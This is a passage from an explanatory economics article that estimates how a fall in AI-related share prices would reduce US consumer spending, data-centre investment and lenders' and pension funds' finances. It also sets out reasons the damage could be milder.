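Baker's figure for the same fall is $720 billion, or a little over 2% of the economy's output. He used a similar wealth effect, 3 cents per dollar, but applied it to all $80 trillion of US stock, including the part owned by foreigners, whose losses would not make Americans spend less. But the $40 trillion figure may be too low, because it probably leaves out shares that households own through funds. Oxford Economics put households' equity holdings at 250% of their disposable income, according to a news summary by AllMind AI. That would be more than $55 trillion,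 and using it in place of $40 trillion would give about $530 billion in lost spending.

Economists disagree even more about the wealth effect itself. Jason Furman, a former economic adviser to President Obama, argued in November that it had been only about 1 cent per dollar of wealth since the pandemic. He reasoned that with a larger effect, the huge rise in share prices would have made consumption an unusually large part of the economy, and it hadn't. At the high end, Oxford Economics estimated 5 cents, up from less than 2 cents in 2010, according to Fortune (2025).

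Baker suggested that Furman might be missing some of the spending. House prices have risen about 20% more than rents since the pandemic, and official statistics treat buying a house as investment. If homeowners think of the extra cost as consumption, they have been spending about $530 billion a year more than the statistics show. Baker called this idea speculative, and it doesn't establish whether those homeowners would cut other spending in a crash.

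The next table shows the percentage by which consumer spending would fall, assuming households own $40 trillion of shares. The 2.6-cent estimate for 2019 comes from Beach, Gamber and Moran's research for the Federal Reserve, which Econbrowser cites.

| Fall in shares | 1 cent per dollar | 2.6 cents | 3.2 cents | 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
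| 35% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 0.9% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 4.4% |

*Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, also studies falls of 25%, 35% and 50%. It is the closest to an official US scenario from 2026, although it is staff research and not the Fed's own forecast. It describes the resulting drops in spending as sizable by historical standards. Falls of more than 25% are rare, but there have been five since the middle of the 20th century.

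Mitra and Rapach found that spending had become more sensitive to the stock market. Beach and colleagues found that people spent 2.6 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, down from 3.4 cents in 2000. They blamed the growing concentration of wealth, since the rich spend less of each extra dollar. Both findings can be true because stock wealth is now 1.5 times as large relative to the economy as it was in 2000. The same percentage fall in stocks would therefore reduce spending, as a share of the economy, by about 15% more than in 2000 (2.6/3.4 × 1.5 ≈ 1.15).

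Much of the lost spending would come from a fairly small group. About 62% of US adults own some stock, often through a retirement account, but most own little. Fortune reported that the top 10% of earners accounted for half of all consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, made a similar point about the richest 20% just after the June sell-offs (Pringle, 2026, *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy*). Those people can afford a loss, but the waiters and builders who depend on their spending may not.

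Consumer spending could slow even without a crash. Bigot and Espic at the Banque de France estimated that rising share prices produced about half of the 2% growth in US consumption in 2025, according to Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026). That contribution would fade if prices merely stopped rising. A good part of it came from AI stocks. JPMorgan economists calculated in October 2025 that 30 AI stocks had added $5.2 trillion to household wealth in a year and $180 billion to annual spending, according to Axios' *JPMorgan* (2025).

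### Cancelled orders and economic growth

If a crash made the hyperscalers cancel data centres, the economy would lose investment as well as consumption. In June, Kelly cited estimates that the hyperscalers' capital spending would rise from $416 billion in 2025 to $739 billion in 2026. The increase equals about 1% of US economic output.

AI investment added less than a full percentage point to US growth, because gross domestic product (GDP) counts only what a country produces itself. When Microsoft installs $1 billion of processors made in Taiwan, investment rises by $1 billion, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract. If half of the extra $323 billion went on imports, the direct contribution to growth would be half a percentage point. Some of the money also pays for data centres outside the US.

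Econbrowser found that imports offset much of the investment in computers and software, so an end to the boom might have little direct effect on US GDP. Much of the loss would fall on the countries that make the equipment. South Korea, which depends heavily on chip exports, would be among the worst affected.

Bivens estimated in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending* that AI was adding a little under one percentage point to growth. That includes the wealth effect, which was probably the larger part. US GDP grew 2.6% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. If his estimate applies to that year, AI accounted for about a third of the growth, which is a lot for one industry, but the economy would still have grown without it.

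Investment adds to economic growth only when it rises. If the hyperscalers spent $739 billion again in 2027, their spending would add nothing to growth that year, even though they would still be building data centres. Cutting that spending by a quarter would reduce demand by about $185 billion. Builders and electricians would then lose work, and chip makers' profits would suffer more than the US economy as a whole.

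### Lenders, pension funds and foreign shareholders

Shareholders take the first losses when an investment fails, and lenders lose money only once the shareholders' stake is gone. Suppose a developer builds a $10 billion data centre with $8 billion of borrowed money. If the main customer leaves and the site's value falls to $5 billion, the developer loses its entire $2 billion and the lenders lose $3 billion. Data-centre lenders face more of this risk than most property lenders, because chips lose value much faster than buildings do.

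Much of this lending comes from private credit, meaning funds that lend investors' money directly to companies rather than through a bank or the public bond market. In October 2025, funds managed by Blue Owl took an 80% stake in the company building Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, a project costing about $27 billion. Much of that was paid for by selling bonds. Meta agreed to rent the site for an initial four years, with options to extend, and guaranteed part of the site's value if it leaves. Investors therefore still depend partly on Meta's financial strength and partly on what the data centre would be worth empty.

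Banks can still lose money if they lend to the funds. If the lender in the earlier example was a fund that had borrowed $3 billion of its $8 billion from a bank, the fund's own investors would bear the $3 billion loss, and the bank would get its money back. The bank would lose money only if the losses passed $5 billion. But nobody outside the funds knows exactly how much they have borrowed or how much their loans are worth, so banks may stop lending to sound and unsound funds alike. The Open Markets Institute's *Brace for Impact*, written with the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, argues that weaknesses in the financial system could turn an AI crash into the next financial crisis.

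The borrowing extends well beyond technology companies. According to The Next Web, the power company NextEra Energy has become the world's largest issuer of hybrid bonds, which have some features of shares, partly to serve data centres. If expected data centres never open, a utility that has already built power plants for them must charge its other customers more or accept a loss.

Pension funds own both the shares and the bonds. When share prices fall, a worker with a 401(k), the usual American retirement account, sees the loss in their balance immediately. A traditional pension pays the same amount whatever happens to shares, so the employer or taxpayer has to make up the loss. Suppose such a fund has $90 billion to cover $100 billion of promised pensions, and half its money is in shares. A 30% fall in share prices would leave it with $76.5 billion and increase the shortfall from $10 billion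 to $23.5 billion. The employer can usually spread the extra payments over many years, which makes the harm to the economy milder but longer-lasting.

Foreign shareholders also face a currency risk. If US shares fell 30% and the dollar fell 10% against the euro, a European investor would lose 37% in euros, because 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. In past crises the dollar often rose as investors looked for safety, which reduced foreigners' losses, but it may not do so in the next one.

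Other countries would also sell less to the US. The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark* warned that Chinese manufacturers would then send even more of their goods elsewhere, adding to the pressure on European and Asian producers. It doubted that investors would let indebted governments such as France's and Britain's borrow much to support their economies.

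### Why the damage could be milder

In 2008 the losses fell on banks and homeowners who had borrowed heavily. Most people who own shares have not borrowed to buy them, so a fall makes them poorer without making them default. Korean margin traders are an exception. Bivens calculated that a 25% fall would destroy about half as much wealth, relative to the economy, as the housing and stock market crashes of 2006 to 2009. A 50% fall would destroy about as much as those crashes did. He also noted that people cut spending less when they lose stock wealth than when they lose housing wealth.

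The largest AI companies could also absorb heavy losses. Alphabet had large cash reserves, and its advertising business would keep making money even if its data centres did not. OpenAI and the smaller data-centre companies had no comparable protection, and Alphabet's guarantees and leases would expose it to losses at some of them.

The most encouraging precedent is 2022, when Americans' stock holdings fell by a quarter relative to GDP but, according to The Economist, consumption kept growing, although more slowly towards the end of the year. The dot-com crash is less comforting. CEPR described the recession of 2001 as fairly mild in output, but the economy took four years to regain the jobs it had lost. The Fed could cut interest rates to soften a crash, as it did then, but only if inflation were low enough, and in the autumn of 2026 the Fed was worried about inflation.

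Econbrowser argued that the fall in share prices up to early November would slow spending without causing a recession, because consumption had grown 2.5% in the year to the third quarter. But it said a disorderly fall could make businesses and households so uncertain that they put off spending. Estimates of the wealth effect don't fully capture that uncertainty.

The June sell-offs did little visible harm to the economy. Even if US households had borne all of the roughly $1.3 trillion in market value that chip makers lost on June 5, and prices had not recovered, household spending would have fallen by only $42 billion a year under the 3.2-cent estimate, or less than 0.2%. Chip shares were still far above their January level, so most long-term holders were richer than at the start of the year. Unemployment fell over the summer, and the S&P 500 reached a new record in October.

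Econbrowser estimated that share prices falling in one week in early November erased $3 trillion, enough to reduce yearly consumption by about $80 billion if prices did not recover. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, but the change was too small and came too soon after the fall to attribute to share prices.
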